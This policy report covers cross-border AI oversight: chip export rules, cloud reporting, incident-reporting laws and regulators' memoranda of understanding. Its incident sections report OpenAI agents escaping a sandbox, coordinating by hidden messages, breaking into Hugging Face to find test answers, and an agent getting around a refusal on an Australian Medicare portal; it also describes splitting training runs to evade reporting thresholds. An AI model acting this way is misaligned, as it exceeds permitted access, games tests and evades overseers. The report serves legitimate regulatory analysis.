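The United Arab Emirates obtained access to American chips through an agreement with the US government. In May 2025 the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42. Its investors include Microsoft, which also has a seat on the company's board, and the state fund Mubadala.

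The campus's first big project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 planned to build and that OpenAI and Oracle planned to operate. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. The two governments said the campus's computing capacity would be for American cloud companies and other approved providers, which would check their customers. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

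Actual permissions came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. If each counts as one B300, the total is about 1.9 billion TPP, or nearly 160 times the threshold for serving Chinese companies.

The UAE now has easier access to chips than the five countries in the November rule. Exports there still generally need a licence, but A&O Shearman notes that BIS presumes it will approve them, and that a separate July 2026 rule gave the UAE more favourable treatment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that no licence is needed when every party to a transaction is on a list of preapproved entities. A Malaysian company, by contrast, faces a case-by-case review.

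The worldwide control on data centres still applies in Abu Dhabi, so G42 would need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company, even if it obtained the chips on favourable terms. There is also some uncertainty about American tenants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, but it is unclear whether this will become policy.

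### Who checks, and who learns the results

Companies do most of the checking under these arrangements. The table shows which information about a data centre in Johor falls under the November rule and which under Malaysia's planned disclosures.

| Who | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Data centre operator | Who rents the chips, how many, and who owns the customer |
| Chip seller | How the operator screens its customers |
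| BIS | What applicants put in licence requests, monthly reports on exempt American recipients, and records it asks for |
| Malaysian government | Chip imports and power use |

G42 sends its reports on the Abu Dhabi campus to the US Commerce Department, and American officials would need the UAE's cooperation to inspect the site. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the licence conditions are, because American law generally keeps information about individual export licences confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The EU's AI Office would have to ask a developer directly about a training run on the campus, and a data embassy there could make another government's law apply as well.

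None of these reports has to describe what a model can do. Even if BIS finds that every chip in Abu Dhabi is in the right building, with secure doors and only approved customers, one of those customers could still train a model that helps people attack computer networks, and release it without testing.

Controlling who uses chips is different from checking that a model is safe. If Cedar, the hypothetical developer in a foreign zone, has Brazilian owners and the zone is in a country with no special licence requirement, its data centre can serve it without asking BIS. If a Chinese company then buys Cedar and makes it a subsidiary, the data centre needs a licence to keep serving it above the threshold, even though the model, the staff and the dangers to the public may be the same.

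The November rule also removed the only part of American export law written specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. Its repeal leaves developers freer to move finished models between data centres, while BIS pays closer attention to the chips in those data centres.

Export controls can still reduce some risks from AI. If a government fears that a foreign military will use advanced models to plan cyberattacks, it has good reason to deny that military chips. BIS could perhaps also make safety tests a condition of some licences, but this would not cover developers that train in the United States, since they need no export licence.

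### Cloud providers as checkpoints

A cloud company knows who is paying for its chips and how long those chips have been running. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that governments use this knowledge by requiring cloud providers to identify customers that rent very large amounts of computing power, keep records about them and report high-risk cases. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report some of those customers' large training runs.

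The November 2026 rule means that, in practice, many foreign data centres must check their customers, but it does not require them to report each large training run. Another rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires licence applicants to list remote users for some chip sales to China.

Reporting by cloud providers would be most useful for models that developers use only internally. A developer that sells nothing may have no duty to tell any government about its model, but if it rents 30,000 chips for three months, its cloud provider knows that a large project is under way. The provider can calculate an upper limit on the number of operations from its billing records, without reading the customer's data or code, so reporting is less intrusive than inspecting the model.

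A compute provider can often guess whether a customer is training a model or serving it to users, though billing records don't show what the chips were doing. Training involves heavy communication between chips and usually keeps them busy for weeks, while serving users tends to follow the working day. A customer could make this harder by disguising a training run, and the provider would need much more access to find out whether the model was dangerous.

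Developers can also avoid reporting requirements by splitting a training run among compute providers. Suppose providers must report any run that reaches 10^26 operations, and a company divides a run of that size equally among four of them, moving the weights after each stage. Each provider handles only 2.5 × 10^25 operations and has nothing to report. A lower threshold would help, but somebody would still have to combine the four reports and recognise that they concern the same model. Shell companies would make that harder, which is a good reason to check who owns each customer as well as its name.

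A more basic problem with reporting by compute providers is that some of the largest developers own their data centres. xAI owns its Memphis site, for example, so no separate provider there could report on it. Even where a separate provider exists, it may not be independent. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so each would be reporting on a company whose success it profits from. A government would need the same reports from developers that own their chips, and some way to audit providers that have a stake in their customers.

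Cloud reporting is therefore useful for detecting large training runs, especially when the developer is small or unfamiliar. Its value depends on who receives the report. A data centre in Johor that gives information to its American chip supplier may satisfy BIS, but Malaysian officials will learn about the training run only if the data centre, the supplier or BIS decides to tell them.

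## Information gaps between regulators

A regulator has an information gap when it lacks a fact it needs and a firm or another authority has that fact. For example, Malaysian officials would have an information gap if they never heard about a large training run in Johor. The remedy depends on why the fact didn't reach the regulator.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting gap | No law requires anyone to report the fact | A new or wider reporting duty |
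| Legal gap | An authority has the fact but may not pass it on | A legal gateway, which is a statutory permission to give confidential information to a named kind of recipient |
| Practical gap | Someone may pass the fact on but doesn't, or does so late | Deadlines, named contacts and regular meetings |
| Expertise gap | The recipient has the fact but can't tell what it means | Specialist staff, standard forms and outside auditors |

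A remedy helps only if it addresses the right gap. For example, allowing California to share reports with Australia would not help if developers had no duty to report to California.

All four gaps concern facts that somebody already knows. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI took days or weeks to find out what its own models had done, and no reporting rule could have helped before then.

### The Hugging Face break-in

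In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, a commercial product called GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Agents running on these models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

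| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents leave messages for each other and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a hacking test, and staff on call let it continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the compromised software offline | OpenAI's responders and, a day later, the software's maker |
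| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody yet knows whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. The companies made the connection three days later by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders had found login details that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its clean-up.

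A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI had told the Commission about its role before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official said that Anthropic, which had just disclosed break-ins by its own models, had also informed the Commission before going public. OpenAI identified its role on 20 July and announced it the next day, so the Commission probably heard within about a day.

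Other authorities may also have heard about the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them. The published accounts do not show that any regulator or safety institute learned of it first and told another.

OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

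OpenAI set the limits of the study. Fortune reports that it covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the signs from May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't settle whether OpenAI should have warned anyone sooner. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

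### The Medicare portal

OpenAI discovered the second incident when it searched its records for similar behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June, an agent researching medical spending had got around restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

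Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, which a minister released on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed the breach. The article dates the breach to 19 June because it was already early morning on that date in Australia.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
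| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tips |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
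| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover the breach and about four more to report it. The news then took nine days to reach the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the same government as the agency that received the email.

At a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He now thought it better to inform them "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

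Information Age's timeline includes no warning from a foreign regulator or safety institute between 10 and 19 September, and no existing agreement through which the news reached Australia. The released documents could omit a confidential contact. But if Australia had received an earlier warning, its staff would probably not have spent five days checking whether an email to a public inbox was genuine.

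### What delayed the news

Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Its government is now considering one, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting deadline might have eliminated most of the four-week delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

The delay inside the government had a practical cause. On 19 September, a member of the minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had called the AI Safety Institute. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, said it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem. Nothing in the released messages suggests that secrecy law prevented the call. A rule that reports of such problems go to one national contact would have helped more here than a new legal power.

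The officials' response also suggested an expertise gap. They rated the incident "low impact" and told the minister that it had no regulatory implications. That was reasonable if they were judging the data, which were mostly aggregate statistics and file names, but they overlooked that the model had met a refusal and found a way around it. An AI safety specialist would have wanted to know about that even if the model had taken nothing.

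OpenAI's responders had a similar problem with the warnings in June and early July. They knew agents were misusing the test software, but according to the company's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

OpenAI took eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach, a delay that calls for better monitoring rather than better reporting. By its own estimate, OpenAI's present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Searching old records is an expensive substitute. OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents.

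By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Each knows what happened to its own systems, but there is no public sign that any regulator has the complete list. A national authority that hears only from local victims can't easily tell whether a fault is isolated or part of a pattern.

### Who must report what, and how fast

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since enacted reporting duties, though only California's is in force. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets more precise deadlines than the AI Act, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

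| | What a developer reports | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures, for models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | The same incidents, if the developer has signed | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
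| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The deadlines matter only if an incident qualifies, and it is doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack did.

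Under the AI Act, a serious incident must result in harm such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. An attack that steals code and login details but injures nobody might not qualify.

The Act also excludes testing done before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts doubt the Act covers these test incidents, while a Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face,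 but the Commission's case is easier to make because GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already a commercial product. It would be harder to apply the Act to an attack carried out only by prototypes.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office knew about another OpenAI incident, "RubyGems", but had received no official report on it. The lack of a formal report matters because such a report must cover corrective measures and the Commission can hold the company to it, whereas a company can choose what to include in an informal briefing.

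The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and by 26 August it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It then sought detailed accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntary ones insufficient. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of both companies. The EU can therefore partly make up for a narrow reporting duty by requesting information, but only if it knows what to ask about.

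California's duty is narrower still. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three of them require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
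2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it does so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out the deception itself. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so KQED slightly overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the third condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage and came nowhere near causing mass injury. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

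This test requires a developer to judge whether its model was deceptive and dangerous before it knows whether it must report. Often only a detailed investigation can establish this, but officials need the report to decide whether to investigate. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards, even when nobody has been hurt. This would mean more paperwork and more false alarms, though a short first notice would keep the burden low.

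California might eventually learn of such an attack through the regular summaries of risks from internal use that developers must separately send to the state. But a developer summarises only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law doesn't set minimum requirements for assessments, a company has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

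### Who may pass a report on

Secrecy law becomes an obstacle when a regulator has a confidential report that a foreign authority needs. Neither incident tested this legal gap, because OpenAI itself held the important facts and was free to tell any government.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. Article 78(5) permits sharing this information with regulatory authorities outside the EU, but only if the exchange is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements. The recipient must also have an arrangement with the Commission or a member state that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

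In July 2026 Arnold and Llerena described such arrangements as an investment that the United States and its allies had yet to make. The Act's wording could also exclude some of the most useful recipients. Most safety institutes have no power to compel developers, so it is unclear whether they count as "regulatory authorities". Services Australia isn't an AI regulator either. A memorandum of understanding could name a contact on each side, but it couldn't widen the Act's list of recipients.

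The California statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services forward reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from employees who raise concerns, to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The list does not include foreign regulators. The provision also does not let officials forward the regular summaries of internal risk, although these may contain the earliest evidence of a dangerous model.

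If California had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, and the 15 days had started on 12 August, the state would have had a report by 27 August, two weeks before Services Australia received its email. State officials could have sent it to the federal government, which could have warned Canberra, but the law would not have obliged either of them to do so. The list does not expressly forbid a direct call to Australia, but an official who shares a confidential report with an unlisted recipient takes a legal risk, and most would probably wait for advice.

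A brief warning is easier to share than a full report. In August, Australia needed to know which system the agent had entered, when, and whom to contact at OpenAI. Article 78(4) preserves authorities' existing rights to issue warnings, and a warning limited to these details could omit everything about how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reason to want limits on who reads their reports. A full account of a failed test can reveal how a company builds its models, which would be useful to a rival. Before forwarding a report, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The state also exempts these reports from its public records law.

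Security is a stronger reason to limit who receives a report while the flaw it describes remains open. OpenAI reported the first flaw privately to the maker of the compromised software on 6 July, which gave the maker time to repair it. Each additional office that holds such a report is another place it could be stolen from.

Governments also want secrecy for themselves. On 18 September McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual consent. The portal had been offline for three days, so attackers could no longer use its flaw. Officials were still checking their logs, but the messages show that staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

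One argument against punishing companies for what they disclose is that they will then tell regulators less. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and on 16 November California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and unfair business practices. Another developer might conclude that OpenAI should not have disclosed the attack.

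But silence might not have protected OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure exposes the most open companies to the most scrutiny. A duty to disclose that applies to every developer removes that disadvantage. Regulators can encourage frankness without promising immunity. For example, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

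Most concerns about sharing a report apply to the public or competitors, not to another regulator that can keep it confidential. Sharing is harder when the other regulator wants to judge how dangerous a model is, because it then needs to know how the test environment worked, what instructions the agents had and which safeguards were off, all of which are commercially sensitive. A regulator could give the full account to a few specialists and send other governments only a warning.

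Too much secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether reporting rules work. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German website for software developers as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when it arrived. The date would have revealed no trade secret, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" or only after the researchers had found the edits.

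## Memoranda of understanding

Regulators that expect to need each other's information usually agree in advance how to ask for it. The agreement is normally a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written commitment to cooperate that is rarely legally binding. Two agencies can sign an MoU quickly because they don't need a treaty or a vote in parliament. For the same reason, an MoU can't give either agency powers it lacks under its own law.

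The best-known agreement of this kind is the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002, revised in 2012) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). IOSCO is the global body for securities regulators, which police share trading and related markets. Its memorandum contains the clauses found in most regulators' MoUs.

### The clauses in use

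Suppose Britain's financial regulator suspects that someone with inside knowledge bought shares in a London company just before a takeover. The orders came through a broker in Singapore, and British officials can't demand that broker's records.

The agreement covers this case. It applies to the enforcement of laws against insider dealing, market manipulation and fraud, and of rules on issuing securities and on brokers, funds and exchanges. Signatories promise each other "the fullest assistance permissible". Singapore's regulator would hand over what it had on file and obtain the rest from the broker and its bank, including enough records to reconstruct the trades, trace the money and identify the account's real owner. It could also question the broker.

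The British regulator must send its request in writing to a named contact office. The regulator must describe the facts, explain what it wants and why that would help, and identify the law that someone may have broken. In an emergency, it can telephone first and send the signed request later. Singapore's staff gather the evidence under their own procedures. If Singapore's law allows it, a British official can attend the interview and suggest questions.

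Singapore can't refuse a request just because the conduct would be legal there. This clause matters for arbitrage because a trader who moves to a country with lighter rules does not automatically put the evidence out of regulators' reach.

Under a separate clause, each signatory promises to make "all reasonable efforts" to share, without being asked, any information it thinks would help another signatory enforce its laws. Without such a clause, a regulator would receive only the information it already had enough suspicion to request.

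Britain may use the records for the purpose stated in its request and for closely related ones, such as a criminal prosecution. Any other use needs Singapore's consent. Both sides must keep the request and the records confidential. If a British court ordered disclosure, the regulator would have to warn Singapore and claim any available legal exemption before complying.

Singapore could refuse on any of four grounds:

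1. Helping would break its own law.
2. It has already started criminal proceedings against the same people on the same facts, or has finally punished them on the same charges. Britain can overcome this objection by showing that it seeks a different kind of penalty.
3. The request doesn't follow the agreement.
4. Refusal serves the public interest or an essential national interest.

It would have to give reasons and consult the British regulator, but the last ground is broad enough to cover almost anything a government considers sensitive. A signatory can also leave the agreement with 30 days' notice, though it must keep protecting the information it has received.

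### No new powers

The memorandum states that it creates no legally binding obligations and does not override domestic law. If Singapore refused the request without a good reason, Britain could complain but could not sue. The suspected trader gains no rights from the memorandum either, and can't use it to block the request.

The word "permissible" limits the signatories' promises to what their legal powers allow. If Singapore's regulator had no legal power to demand bank records, signing would not give it one. The agreement sets out whom to contact, what to send and how the recipient will treat it. It also gives each regulator a reason to help others, since that regulator may need help in return.

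An AI regulator could copy the whole memorandum and still be unable to share much information. If California's Office of Emergency Services signed the same text with Australia, it would probably still have to withhold its incident reports, because the state's AI law does not list foreign regulators among the permitted recipients.

### How IOSCO turned a promise into legal reform

IOSCO deals with this limit by checking applicants' laws before they sign. An applicant fills in a questionnaire and supplies copies of the statutes it relies on. According to IOSCO's *MoU FAQS*, the applicant must prove, among other things, that it can take statements, share information and get past secrecy laws. Experts from other regulators verify the answers, and a committee of senior IOSCO officials decides whether to admit the applicant. A regulator that lacks a required power can publicly commit to seeking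 it and apply again once its legislature grants it.

Some countries changed their laws to qualify as signatories. A-Team Insight reports that South Korea and Uruguay became full signatories only after fixing gaps in their regulators' powers. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* reported that 67 jurisdictions had qualified and another 43 had gone through the checks but still had legal obstacles to remove.

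IOSCO later put pressure on members that had not signed its memorandum. *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* (Flanagan, 2013) reported that 97 of the 125 eligible members had signed by September 2013. IOSCO decided to bar the others from nominating candidates for its leadership, and to suspend their votes and their seats on policy committees. The memorandum now has 131 signatories, according to IOSCO's 2026 work plan. Mondo Visione, a financial markets news site, names Belize's regulator as the latest to join as of IOSCO's 2026 annual meeting.

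Linking 131 regulators in pairs would take 8,515 separate agreements (131 × 130 ÷ 2), each with its own terms. A single shared text avoids this and lets a new member immediately ask all the others for help.

Regulators use the agreement often. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 Years of Facilitating Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation* reports that information exchanges rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. Some of that growth reflects the larger membership. The totals also don't show how long regulators waited for answers or whether the answers were useful.

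By 2017 the original agreement covered too few kinds of assistance. IOSCO's *Text of the EMMoU*, the enhanced version, cites the global financial crisis and changes in technology as reasons for expanding it. *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, lists the additions, including auditors' working papers, telephone and internet records, and the power to make people attend interviews. Far fewer regulators have signed this version. It had 30 signatories in May 2025, after Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The enhanced version requires more of national law, which probably explains part of the difference.

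The entry check is limited to what an applicant's laws allow it to do and doesn't cover how it behaves. IOSCO can remove a signatory that becomes unwilling or unable to cooperate, but only after a hearing and a decision by its senior officials.

### Evidence that the agreement changed behaviour

Roger Silvers, an accounting researcher, studied the agreement's effects in *Cross-Border Cooperation between Securities Regulators* (2020). Countries joined in different years, so he could compare foreign companies whose home regulators had signed with those whose regulators had not yet signed. He linked signing to more enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involving foreign companies, and to more liquid trading in their shares, meaning that investors could more easily buy and sell them without moving the price much.

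Silvers, Mark Lang, Mark Maffett and James Omartian used the same differences in timing in *Regulatory Cooperation and Foreign Portfolio Investment* (2020). They found that mutual funds invested more abroad when regulators could cooperate under the agreement, as one would expect if fund managers believed that fraud in those markets had become harder to hide.

These are the best studies available of whether a regulators' MoU has any effect, and both suggest that it does. But many countries had just given their regulators new powers so that they could join, and a government that does this may be improving its markets in other ways too. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of the MoU and the reforms it required, and an MoU with no entry conditions might have much less effect.

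Neither study measured whether firms stopped moving business to countries with lighter rules, but Lang and his co-authors' result suggests an indirect effect on arbitrage. If cooperation attracts foreign investment, a country that wants investment has a reason to cooperate, which counters the temptation to attract firms with weak supervision. The regulator of Kazakhstan's Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC) advertised its own membership. AIFC's *Astana Financial Services Authority signs the IOSCO Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* presents the signing as confirmation that the centre's rules on exchanging information meet global standards.

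### Three regulators in one country

The AIFC also provides a test of an MoU in easier conditions. In 2020 its regulator, the Astana Financial Services Authority (AFSA), signed an information agreement with Kazakhstan's central bank and its domestic financial regulator. All three belong to the same state, and the heads of the other two sit on the council that sets the centre's strategy.

The agreement in Kazakhstan covered confidential information and let each authority make official requests to the others. It also allowed them to share information without a request, but did not require it. The IMF found in 2023 that the agreement did not encourage such sharing, and that its drafting did not "inspire more open sharing". Signatories to IOSCO's text are at least asked to make an effort to share information unprompted.

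The IMF recommended a review of the agreement and a standing group that would meet every three or six months to discuss risks across the two systems. It also wanted the three authorities to sign and publish a Financial Stability Protocol within a year, setting out their common objectives, who was responsible for what and how they would work together.

The table traces what happened next, using the IMF's 2024 review of the economy, which includes the authorities' own account of their progress, and its *Republic of Kazakhstan 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026).

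| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The three authorities sign the information agreement |
| Mid-2023 | The IMF examines it and recommends a protocol |
| December 2023 | Kazakhstan's Financial Stability Council approves a plan to carry out the IMF's recommendations |
| March 2024 | The authorities create a working group on links between the two financial systems, which meets three times by the autumn |
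| June 2024 | The domestic regulator sends the president proposals to divide responsibilities and prevent regulatory arbitrage |
| End of November 2025 | The authorities report that the working group has set out provisions for better information-sharing |

The IMF's January 2026 report contains no sign that the authorities had adopted the protocol. When asked about it, they pointed to the working group. The group is still progress, because it fills the gap the IMF identified in 2023 and at first met about as often as the IMF had suggested. It is harder to judge whether its members now volunteer information, because the authorities published no count of what they shared.

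The authorities made less visible progress on arbitrage. The IMF had asked them to reduce duplication between the two sets of rules and harmonise what remained. The 2026 report leaves the space for their comments on this recommendation blank. The IMF's *Kazakhstan* (2025), a statement from November, still called for effective coordination on digital financial assets between the centre and national regulators.

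Kazakhstan dealt with a similar problem outside the AIFC by changing the law. The IMF had asked it to clarify how the central bank and the domestic regulator divide responsibility for risks to the whole financial system, and to update their MoU on financial stability. Legislation clarifying their powers took effect on 31 August 2025. An MoU between equals is poorly suited to dividing responsibilities, because one agency gains authority and the other loses it. The regulator's decision to take its AIFC proposals to the president fits this explanation.

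MoUs can also open markets to each other's firms before their rules match. In September, AFSA (2026) announced an agreement with Georgia's central bank on mutual access for firms in capital markets and asset management. It builds on a 2018 MoU on information exchange, and the two sides only "intend to work towards" practical arrangements. If they succeed, a firm could choose the lighter of the two regimes and serve both markets, unless each regulator first checks that the other's rules are strong enough. AFSA does promise closer supervision and more information exchange alongside the new access.

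### BCCI and the limits of a college

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) shows how much a group of cooperating supervisors can miss. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972, and it grew to have offices in about 70 countries. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Senior managers ran the group largely from London.

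Under this structure, no supervisor could see the whole bank. The group was legally based in Luxembourg but did almost all its business elsewhere, and Luxembourg's small supervisory staff could not oversee a bank of that size. The Bank of England could inspect the British branches but relied on Luxembourg to judge the group. Until 1987, the two main banks had different auditors. BCCI could therefore move bad loans between its companies and show each supervisor a healthier set of accounts.

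In 1988 supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a "college" to share information about the bank BCCI. Authorities from other places, including Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands, joined later. The college met for three years without uncovering the scale of the bank's fraud. Much of the information its members could exchange came from BCCI and was false, and no member had both the duty and the legal power to investigate the bank worldwide.

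Supervisors were also slow to act on warnings, so better communication would not have been enough. In early 1990 BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, told the Bank of England that some transactions appeared false. The supervisors let the bank keep operating while its main shareholders in Abu Dhabi put in money and planned a reorganisation. In March 1991 the Bank of England ordered a special investigation by Price Waterhouse, which reported massive fraud that June. Regulators in several countries closed BCCI on 5 July.

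Lord Justice Bingham led the official British inquiry, which reported in October 1992. He criticised the Bank of England's supervision and regarded the college as a poor substitute for one supervisor who could see the whole group.

Banking authorities responded mainly by changing who was responsible. In 1992 the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors behind the international capital rules, issued minimum standards for international banks:

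- A capable home supervisor should oversee each bank's worldwide business.
- Both the home and the host supervisor should consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
- The home supervisor should have the right to collect information from those offices.
- A host that finds these conditions unmet can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The Basel Committee's standards were not binding either, but governments wrote similar rules into law. Congress had already required foreign banks wanting to open in the United States to show that their home supervisor oversaw the whole group. A 1995 European directive made banks keep their head office in the same country as their registered office, so a bank could no longer register in Luxembourg and run itself from London. The directive also required auditors to report serious problems to supervisors and gave supervisors more legal scope to share confidential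 information.

Supervisory colleges remained in use after the BCCI scandal, and after the 2008 financial crisis G20 leaders called for one for every major cross-border financial firm. The home supervisor now normally leads the college, and the other members know whom to press when something looks wrong. An MoU often governs what information the members share. This arrangement works better than BCCI's college did because the division of responsibility comes first and the agreement to share information supports it.

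### Agreements between AI safety institutes

Governments began signing MoUs on advanced AI before most of them had any law on it. On 1 April 2024 Britain and the United States signed one that placed no requirements on developers. They agreed that their safety institutes would develop tests together and share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. They also said they intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and would explore exchanging staff.

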